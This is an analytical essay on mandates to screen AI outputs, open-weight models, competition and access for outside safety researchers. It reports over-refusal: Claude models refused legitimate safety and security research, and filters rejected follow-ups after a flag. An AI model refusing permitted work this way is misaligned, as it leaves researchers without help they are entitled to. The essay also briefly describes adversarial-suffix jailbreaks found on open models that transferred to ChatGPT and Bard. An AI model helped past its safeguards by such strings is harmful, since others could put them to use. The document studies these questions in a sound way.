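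The check needs very little computing power, since a list of 10,000 terms takes up little more than 100 kilobytes and any phone can search it almost instantly. The burden is running an activation system and an update service for as long as people use the product. A volunteer project that posts a model for download has neither, while phone makers already have both, including Oppo and Lenovo, which helped draft the standard.

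The rule probably doesn't apply to that project anyway. The standard defines a provider as someone who offers a service to the public through an interface, and files on a download page are not obviously a service. Section 6.7 therefore applies to the phone maker that installs a published model, but probably not to the developer who published it or the enthusiast who runs it on a home computer. Keywords are a poor way to check pictures, and no one seems to have published an evaluation of how often the on-device check catches anything.

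California ran into a similar problem with its Digital Age Assurance Act of 2025, which is not about AI output. The law requires operating-system providers to ask for a user's age at account setup and to pass an age range to apps. Apple and Microsoft can do that, but Slater (2026) explains in *Supporting Openness & Safety* that volunteers maintain some versions of the free operating system Linux, which may have no central user accounts. The law also seemed to make people who had contributed pieces of code responsible for complying.

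After open-source groups objected, legislators revised the law so that anyone who distributes an operating system or app under a licence that lets recipients copy, redistribute and modify it does not count as an operating-system provider. Colorado took a similar approach. Slater argues that duties should match what each party actually knows and controls, but does not conclude that open projects should be exempt from regulation in general.

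By that principle, a screening duty belongs with hosts and deployers, who can see the output. California's licence test would be riskier to copy. Leaving a few Linux users without an age signal does limited harm, whereas an exempt image generator could supply every nudification site. An exemption based on the licence would also cover both a student and Meta, because the licence doesn't depend on the developer's size.

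### What "adequate" could mean for a published image model

Open-source systems are not exempt from the EU's ban on AI-generated intimate images, because the AI Act's open-source exemption doesn't apply to practices prohibited by Article 5 (Alexandersson, 2026, *EU reglerar nu vad AI får skapa*). However, the ban covers AI "systems", and under the Act's recitals a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. Alexandersson therefore thinks it is unclear whether publishing weights alone falls under the ban. Someone who fine-tunes a published model to undress people and offers the result as a finished system may well be covered.

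A developer that publishes an image model with a ready-to-use interface has more reason to worry. Several of the safeguards listed in Recital 12 work only if the provider runs the model. A developer can't detect abuse in requests it never receives, and anyone running the model can change the prompts. TNW's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps* reports that negotiators included the exception for effective safeguards in order to spare general-purpose models that already filter such images, which are mostly offered as closed services.

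A developer's best defence may be that the rule applies only if a user can obtain the prohibited images without significant technical modification. Suppose one developer trains a model on nude images and supplies a separate classifier to block nude outputs. Another removes nude images from its training data, tests the model, and finds that it can't produce realistic nudity unless someone retrains it. The second developer has a good argument that retraining is a significant modification. The first developer's defence is weaker, because a user only has to leave out the classifier, and that may not count as significant.

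If the authorities take this view, "adequate" will in practice mean cleaning the data, testing the bare model and keeping records of both. A small developer could afford the testing, which would cost roughly $46,000 at the official wage rates used earlier. But its model would lose lawful uses such as life drawing and medical illustration. A competitor with a closed model could use a classifier to block only the prohibited uses and keep the lawful ones.

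The German company Black Forest Labs publishes the weights of some of its Flux image models and sells access to others. If screening rules made publishing weights too risky, the company could stop publishing them and keep selling access, so it might lose little. The firms that fine-tune and host the published models would lose much more.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Debate over open-weight models intensified in July 2026, mostly for reasons unrelated to screening. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored near the top of industry benchmarks at a far lower price than comparable American models, according to Just Security. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting subscribers because demand had exceeded its computing capacity. Moonshot published the weights later that month, so other companies could serve the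 customers it had turned away.

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, responded on 17 July in a post that onusoz (2026) reproduced. Ball judged K3 roughly equal to the best public models of early 2026 at programming tasks, but called open-weight models "effectively ungovernable" and argued that they discourage investment in AI. He guessed that the Trump administration would eventually create "large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. In his view, vague official warnings would be enough to make banks and other regulated companies back away from these models, even without a ban.

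David Sacks called it completely unacceptable to use regulatory uncertainty as a weapon, according to IT之家's *OpenAI高管批Kimi K3开源，硅谷多方驳斥其观点* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. Other critics saw regulatory capture. Ball replied that the post was a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supports open models until AI becomes too dangerous to release openly.

The mechanism Ball described could also work by accident. If nobody knows whether a published model has adequate safeguards, a bank's lawyers may rule it out without any official telling them to. Ball also warned that too much legal risk would deter large cloud companies from hosting Chinese models and send start-ups to less reputable hosts. A vague screening duty could have the same effect.

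On 24 July, a group of companies published the open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (Nvidia, 2026). It had 25 signatories at first and more than 270 by 3 August, according to Microsoft's copy. The companies argued that published weights let start-ups and universities build on advanced models without training their own, and make it easier for customers to change suppliers. They wanted the government to invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and to avoid "premature restrictions". They did not discuss output screening, but they conceded that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

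Google and OpenAI signed within days, although both mostly sell closed models, but Anthropic did not. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) observed that a company's position often matches how it makes money. Nvidia sells more chips when there are more models to run, while cheap open-weight models put pressure on the prices of companies that sell access to their models. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official quoted by The Decoder, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power.

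In a reply published by Anthropic, Amodei agreed that open weights expand access and strengthen competition for at least some uses. He wanted the mandatory safety tests he had proposed in June to cover open and closed models alike. Just Security favours a similar rule as a condition for selling in the United States. The same test could be harder for open-weight developers to pass. A closed developer could submit its model with its classifiers, but an open-weight developer would have to pass without them because some users will run the model that way.

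The US government has so far not restricted published models. A White House framework for cooperation before release states that it does not restrict open models after they are released, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026).

### How much people use open-weight models

Estimates of how much open-weight models are used depend on which customers are counted. In December 2025 a study of 100 trillion tokens of OpenRouter traffic found that open-weight models handled about a third of it. In the same month Menlo Ventures put the open-weight share of business use at 11 per cent, down from 19 per cent a year earlier. OpenRouter attracts developers who compare prices for each task, while large companies often sign contracts with one supplier. Both figures predate the release of Kimi K3.

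The investment firm a16z (Andreessen Horowitz) writes that 80 per cent of developers building with open-source tools use Chinese ones. That figure covers only developers who use open-source tools. If they made up a quarter of all developers, for example, a fifth of all developers would be using Chinese open-source tools.

Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by a few months. In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated the average lag at about three months, and Ball's comparison implies a similar or slightly longer lag for K3. Laboratories also have stronger models they haven't released, so the gap between the best models of each kind is wider than the gap between public ones.

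A model that costs a third as much per token saves the customer nothing if it needs three times as many tokens for the same task. Ball found K3 "very token hungry" and doubted that it was cheap to run. Even so, Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that American companies are increasingly choosing Chinese open-weight models because they cost less.

### Copies that nobody can recall

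There is a serious case for restricting some open-weight models. A developer that has published its weights can release a better version but can't fix existing copies, whereas a closed developer can correct its service the same day it finds a flaw. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* lists K3's lack of guardrails among the features that have alarmed US security officials. Amodei is most worried about biology, where an attacker might use a capable model to turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years.

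Exempting open-weight models from a screening mandate could also draw misuse towards them. When British pornography sites had to check ages, visitors moved to sites that did not check. People who want prohibited images have the same reason to move from screened services to models they can run themselves, and many already have. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Will Hawkins, Chris Russell and Brent Mittelstadt found nearly 35,000 publicly downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since late 2022, and 96 per cent of the variants targeted women.

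People made these variants by adapting existing models, so stricter duties on the original developers would not remove them. New duties could only make future models harder to misuse, and how much that would help depends on what older models can already do. Anyone who wants to make nude images already has capable models, so making the next one harder to misuse would prevent only some of the harm. The benefit could be much larger for biological weapons if no published model yet gives an attacker serious help. Ball thought models as capable as K3 made the world only slightly more dangerous, but expected later ones to make a noticeable difference.

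Restrictions would also affect honest users more reliably than dishonest ones. The law firm Mishcon de Reya thinks limits on access may favour large AI companies without stopping sophisticated attackers. Amodei similarly argues that a ban on use by American businesses might not stop those he fears, since they are unlikely to be legitimate businesses.

### The effect on competition

Requiring hosts to screen outputs would raise the price of open-weight models without making them uncompetitive. Suppose a closed developer charges 0.6 cents for an answer and a host charges 0.2 cents for one from an open-weight model. Renting a text filter at AWS's US price would add 0.03 cents to each, which is 5 per cent of the closed developer's price and 15 per cent of the host's. The host would still charge little more than a third of what the closed developer does. Even if some small hosts shut down, customers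 would still have an alternative to the leading laboratories.

The original developer could lower this cost by publishing a probe or a tested classifier with the weights. A host with 200 models would then not have to build a probe for each one. But the developer earns nothing from the hosts, so Nvidia could afford to do this more easily than a university could.

Competition would suffer much more if developers stopped publishing. The formal model by Qiu and colleagues suggests which models would disappear first. A developer that opens its model completely gains

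εα₁ − α₀,

where α₀ is the model's performance at release, which also determines the cost of releasing it, α₁ is its performance after another firm has fine-tuned it, and ε is how much the developer's reputation gains from each unit of final performance. Fine-tuning improves the model by (1 − c)/2, where c is the cost of running it relative to revenue.

If ε is 0.5 and c is 0.1, the developer gains from opening the model only if its performance, α₀, is below 0.45. A legal risk that costs the developer 0.1 whenever it publishes would lower that limit to 0.25. Models with performance between 0.25 and 0.45 would then become unprofitable to publish. These are the best of the models that developers would otherwise have opened, and the ones that put the most pressure on the prices of closed models. The values are invented, and the formula leaves out income from related products, such as Nvidia's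 chips. A company with such income might keep publishing after others had stopped.

Losing the strongest open-weight models would help the leading closed developers even if no firm went out of business. In the price example, the closed developer's nearest remaining rival might charge 0.5 cents instead of 0.2, which would give the developer less reason to cut its own price. Ball feared that open-weight models would reduce investment in AI, but Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues that customers who switch to a cheaper model are showing that the best one isn't worth its price to them.

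An exemption for open-weight models would protect large developers as well as small ones, since Meta, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and Alibaba all publish weights. Qiu and colleagues note that Google releases weaker open models alongside stronger closed ones, so a large company can use such an exemption for part of its range. They also point out that the AI Act's lighter documentation rules for open-source models exclude models that the developer monetises. A condition like that suits a company that earns its money elsewhere better than a start-up that has to charge for its model.

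Free models from large companies can hurt small developers. A start-up that trains its own model and sells access to it has to compete with whatever Meta or Alibaba gives away. The small firms that benefit most clearly are those that fine-tune, host or deploy the free models. A duty on hosts and deployers would make these same firms responsible for screening, but they would probably be better off renting a filter than losing the models they depend on.

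## Who could do safety research under a screening mandate

Safety researchers also depend on published weights, and many need to get models to produce the outputs that a screening duty would block. Most don't work for the companies whose models they study, so a mandate could change who does safety research as well as who sells AI.

### The field in numbers

The broadest count covers 55,794 papers that three leading machine-learning conferences had accepted since 2019. A language model classed 2,328 of them as AI safety, based on their titles and abstracts. Safety's share rose from 0.3 per cent in 2019 to 8.3 per cent in 2026. Google DeepMind staff appeared on 107 of the safety papers, OpenAI staff on 74 and Anthropic staff on 51, so these companies contributed to at most a tenth. About three quarters had no link to any safety organisation or funder that the count tracked, which suggests that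 ordinary university departments did much of the work. The companies' share would probably be larger if the count included blog posts and technical reports.

A September 2025 count found about 620 full-time staff at organisations doing technical safety research and 490 at organisations working on policy and advocacy, compared with roughly 300 and 100 in 2022. It relied on searching for organisations and estimating their staff numbers from their websites. One academic replied that it listed 10 people at a university centre that had about 18, and that it missed researchers who don't call their work AI safety.

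Estimates for the companies vary even more. The same count included 85 technical safety researchers across OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, a summary of Olson's (2026) Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, gives a figure of about 373 people working on AI safety, or 3.4 per cent of the staff at those three companies and xAI, but does not explain which jobs count.

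Britain has one of the largest government teams. Its AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has over 100 technical staff and £360 million in public funding, while its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times report published in The Star. IFP, an American think tank, puts the US institute's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million. Independent evaluators are smaller. METR and Apollo Research, two of the best known, had 31 and 19 staff in the 2025 count.

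Private funding is growing quickly. The 13 funders in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026, up from roughly $570 million in 2025. The total includes some money twice, and more than half of it is Coefficient Giving's budget for catastrophic risks, which may also cover risks unrelated to AI.

Some of the money comes from the companies under study. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, accounts for $250 million of the expected total. OpenAI gave about £5.6 million to a British-led fund for alignment research. UK AISI says the fund has £27 million and has made 60 grants. OpenAI says it has no influence over which projects the fund selects. But TNW argues that independent scrutiny increasingly depends on what the leading laboratories are worth. If a mandate entrenched those laboratories, it could increase funding for outside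 research while making that research less independent.

### What a filter hides from a researcher

Filters already block some legitimate research by mistake. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters* warns customers that the company's weapons filters can do this. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that security researchers had found Claude refusing to continue work they had already begun. Once the system had flagged something in a conversation, it could reject even a simple follow-up, so the researchers had to start again. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes similar problems with a later model.

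These anecdotes don't show how often researchers run into such blocks. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026), a study of refusals in cybersecurity, found no earlier work that systematically measured their effect on legitimate defenders. Common benchmarks count every refusal as a success.

Models can also refuse without any filter, but developers can train them to refuse less. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an early version of Opus 4.5 often refused to help with safety research. UK AISI found almost no such refusals in two newer models, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

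A user's stated purpose can also affect whether a model refuses a request. In one experiment in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), Claude's refusal rate rose from 15–17 per cent to 51 per cent when the user said the work was not for research. A screening system can't safely rely on such statements, because an attacker can claim to be a researcher.

Better classifiers would reduce mistakes, but they would make some research harder, because a tester often needs to see the prohibited output. Suppose a university team makes 1,000 attempts to get prohibited text from each of two versions of a model. The old version produces it 40 times and the new one 20 times, a fairly clear improvement. If an output filter catches 95 per cent of the prohibited text, the team sees two successes with the old version and one with the new, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Counting the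 blocked answers would help only if the service showed whether the filter or the model had stopped each one. The developer's own staff can avoid this problem by turning the filter off.

Leading developers already filter their models' outputs, so a mandate would change little for researchers who use their services. It would matter more to researchers who use smaller hosts to avoid those filters. If every host had to screen outputs, these researchers would need to run open-weight models on their own machines.

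### Access by permission

Developers usually respond by making exceptions for approved users. Anthropic has a form for security researchers who want an exemption, and OpenAI invites eligible biologists to apply for "Trusted Access". In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, one user complained that a coding tool had stopped partway through a research task, about a year after they first reported the problem.

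Developers have good reasons to check users as well as their requests. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* explains that a scientist and someone planning a biological attack could ask many of the same questions, and that an attacker can split a project into dozens of innocent-looking tasks. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) therefore proposes that only verified users should receive answers that could be either useful or dangerous.

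If developers verify researchers themselves, they choose who may investigate them. Stanford HAI reports that leading companies' terms of service prohibit outside safety research and expose researchers to bans or legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for a safe harbour, a promise not to punish good-faith research. *A safe harbor for AI evaluation and red teaming* divides this promise into a legal one not to sue and a technical one not to suspend accounts. OpenAI responded to an early draft of the paper by extending its legal protection to "academic model safety research".

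Progress since then has been partial. In January 2026 HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, published a standard set of protections that AI companies can adopt, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne launches Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor* (2026). CyberScoop compares it with the US Justice Department's 2022 decision to stop prosecuting good-faith security research under the main computer crime law. The US Copyright Office has concluded that a ban on bypassing digital locks doesn't cover some common ways of testing AI, but the Center for Cybersecurity Policy warns that other techniques still carry legal risk.

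Under a screening mandate, outside researchers would need more than a safe harbour, which protects them from the company but doesn't stop the filter from blocking answers. The company might break the law by turning the filter off for them. The EU's AI Act exempts systems built solely for scientific research and testing before release, but neither exemption clearly covers an outsider who tests a commercial service.

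Legislators could authorise unscreened access for research and let a regulator decide who gets it. The EU's Digital Services Act already does something similar for data. National regulators approve researchers, and the largest platforms must then give them the data. Such a right needs enforcement. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

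### Research that needs the weights

Interpretability researchers study the numbers inside a model to learn how it produces an answer. This is the largest branch of safety research in the conference count, with 657 papers, or 28 per cent. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) identifies no closed model whose developer gives researchers access to its internal states. Outside researchers therefore need open-weight models for this work, though nobody seems to have counted what share of interpretability papers use them.

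The nearest evidence comes from *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), which reviewed more than 500 papers that mentioned any of eight families of open-weight models and found 258 that needed access to the weights. Of these, 67 per cent fine-tuned a model and 27 per cent examined its internals. A second sample covered 137 papers that used closed models, and in these the researchers did almost nothing but send prompts. According to CSET's summary, nearly 90 per cent of the papers that needed weights involved academic institutions.

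If developers stopped publishing their strongest models, this research would continue for a while on older ones. Most models in the sample had between 7 and 70 billion parameters, small enough for a university to run on one chip or a small cluster. The research would become less useful as the models outsiders could study fell further behind those in public use, because findings about an old, small model may not hold for a new one a hundred times its size.

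According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), openly releasing a model's weights lets more people check developers' claims, but nobody can fully reproduce the model's training without the data and code.

### Would compliance work count as research?

A broad mandate would also compete with research for staff. The hypothetical broad duty estimated earlier would take 5,000 hours of engineering and 6,800 hours of testing in its first year, the work of six or seven people. If a hundred firms each built their own system, they would need about 650 people, more than the 2025 count of people working in technical safety research.

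Most of that work would not require an experienced safety researcher. Training fellowships expect to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, and some could fill these jobs. Senior researchers who can supervise them are much scarcer, and companies would want the same people to run compliance teams. UK AISI already struggles to recruit. It pays most staff no more than £145,000 a year, and many gave up multimillion-dollar pay packages at AI companies.

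Earlier compliance industries give mixed reason to hope that compliance firms would do safety research. The GDPR created a large demand for privacy advisers and consent software, but much of the work is applying known rules. The American payment processor Heartland passed an assessment under the card industry's security standard in 2008, and the following year it disclosed a breach that had exposed about 130 million cards. An assessor can confirm that a firm took the required precautions without discovering that they are inadequate. Clients also often keep assessment results confidential, so other firms learn little from them.

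Screening can still produce useful research. Anthropic and Google DeepMind needed cheaper filters, and both published methods that others can study. This work teaches researchers more about detecting harmful output than about why a model produces it. A mandate that paid only for better filters might not increase funding for interpretability.

### How a mandate could widen the group

Compulsory outside testing would create paid work for independent evaluators. Amodei suggests that private organisations authorised and inspected by the government could test frontier models. If a hundred firms each bought half of their testing from outside evaluators under the broad screening duty, those evaluators would need about 190 full-time testers, nearly four times the combined staff of METR and Apollo in the 2025 count.

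The independence of outside evaluators would depend on who hired them. An evaluator that needs a developer to renew its contract has a reason not to fail that developer. A regulator could reduce that pressure by assigning evaluators and paying them from a levy on developers. It could also require evaluators to publish their methods so that universities could check and improve them.

Shared tools could help researchers who have no contract. ROOST, a nonprofit founded in 2025 with backing from technology companies and foundations, develops free safety software. It worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight classifiers that apply a written policy and output an explanation of how they applied it. A researcher can change one sentence of the policy and see which decisions change, which is impossible with a filter hidden inside a commercial service.

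Mandatory reporting could supply evidence that outsiders can't gather. California now requires frontier developers to report serious incidents, but the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Those may show that a type of failure is becoming more common without giving researchers enough detail to reproduce it.

### What outsiders have found

Outsiders have repeatedly found serious flaws in finished products. UK AISI has found major safety gaps in every leading model it has tested, and its team recently took about six hours to get past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot. The institute shares its findings with the companies so they can fix the problems.

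Open weights can also help outsiders find flaws in closed models. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), a team mostly from Carnegie Mellon University and the Center for AI Safety used open-weight models to find strings of characters that defeated refusal training. Some of these strings also worked on ChatGPT and Google's Bard, without the method needing access to their weights.

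In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported more than 1,000 verified child abuse images in LAION-5B, a public dataset that developers had used to train Stable Diffusion. An output classifier would not have revealed where a model had learned to make such images.

The best evidence that outside scrutiny changes products comes from facial analysis. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how well systems from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ identified a person's gender from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but no more than 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. A follow-up study found that all three companies had sharply reduced their errors. It also found that Amazon's system, which the first study had not tested, misclassified 31 per cent of darker-skinned women.

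These cases don't prove that the developers would never have found the flaws. Companies find many problems themselves and fix them without telling anyone. The value of outsiders depends on whether they look in different places. Suppose a developer's own team finds 80 per cent of serious flaws, and each of two outside groups finds 30 per cent. If their chances of finding a flaw are independent, together they miss about 10 per cent (0.2 × 0.7 × 0.7). If the outsiders use the developer's methods and find only what its team has already found, together they still miss 20 per cent. If a mandate gave every evaluator the same checklist, adding testers could therefore reveal few additional flaws.

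### The case for a few supervised developers

Some people would accept fewer developers in return for closer control of each one. A government institute with 100 technical staff could assign 20 to each of five developers, but only two to each of fifty. Rich developers can also afford strong security and better classifiers, and they can fix a flaw before attackers hear of it. UK AISI has some experience of working closely with a developer. It tested an early version of Opus 4.5 through its collaboration with Anthropic, and published findings on the Mythos model six days after the company announced it.

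The argument depends on supervisors having enough power. UK AISI has no regulatory authority, and companies don't tell it how they train their leading models. It also keeps much of its research private, so other researchers can't check that work.

Relying on a few laboratories also makes it harder to replace the people who leave them. In one week in February 2026, at least four senior figures left OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, according to Tech Brew's *One exit after another* (2026). One was Mrinank Sharma, first author of Anthropic's original Constitutional Classifiers paper. Researchers who leave can continue such work elsewhere only if they have access to suitable models.

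A market with few developers could still have many safety researchers. Two companies build most of the world's large airliners, yet independent investigators examine the wreckage after a crash and publish what they find. Safety researchers would need a similar legal right of access to AI systems, and a government could create one without waiting for more competition.

### What to measure

No study seems to have measured how a screening mandate changed who does safety research. Several simple measures would help.

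| Measure, before and after | Sign that the group is narrowing | What could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Safety papers with no author from a frontier developer | Their share falls | Companies may publish more for other reasons |
| A fixed set of legitimate research requests, sent monthly | Services block more of them | Developers may change their models at the same time |
| Applications for research access | Longer waits, or more refusals for small institutions | Discouraged researchers may never apply |
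| Age of the models that outsiders study | The gap behind the newest models widens | Researchers may choose old models because they are cheap |
| Flaws that outsiders report and developers confirm | Fewer reports | Models may have become safer |

The EU ban on intimate images allows a possible comparison between research on image models and research on text models, because it covers images, video and audio but not text. Suppose European researchers publish 100 safety papers on each in the year before the ban, and 90 on image models and 120 on text models a year later. Image research has then fallen by 25 per cent relative to text. The ban might also attract researchers to image models, which would hide some of the damage, so the comparison would need figures from outside Europe.

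Researchers can still count earlier papers by publication date, but waiting times and blocked requests are harder to recover. The EU ban is already in force, so researchers will have no European baseline for those two measures unless developers kept the records and agree to share them.
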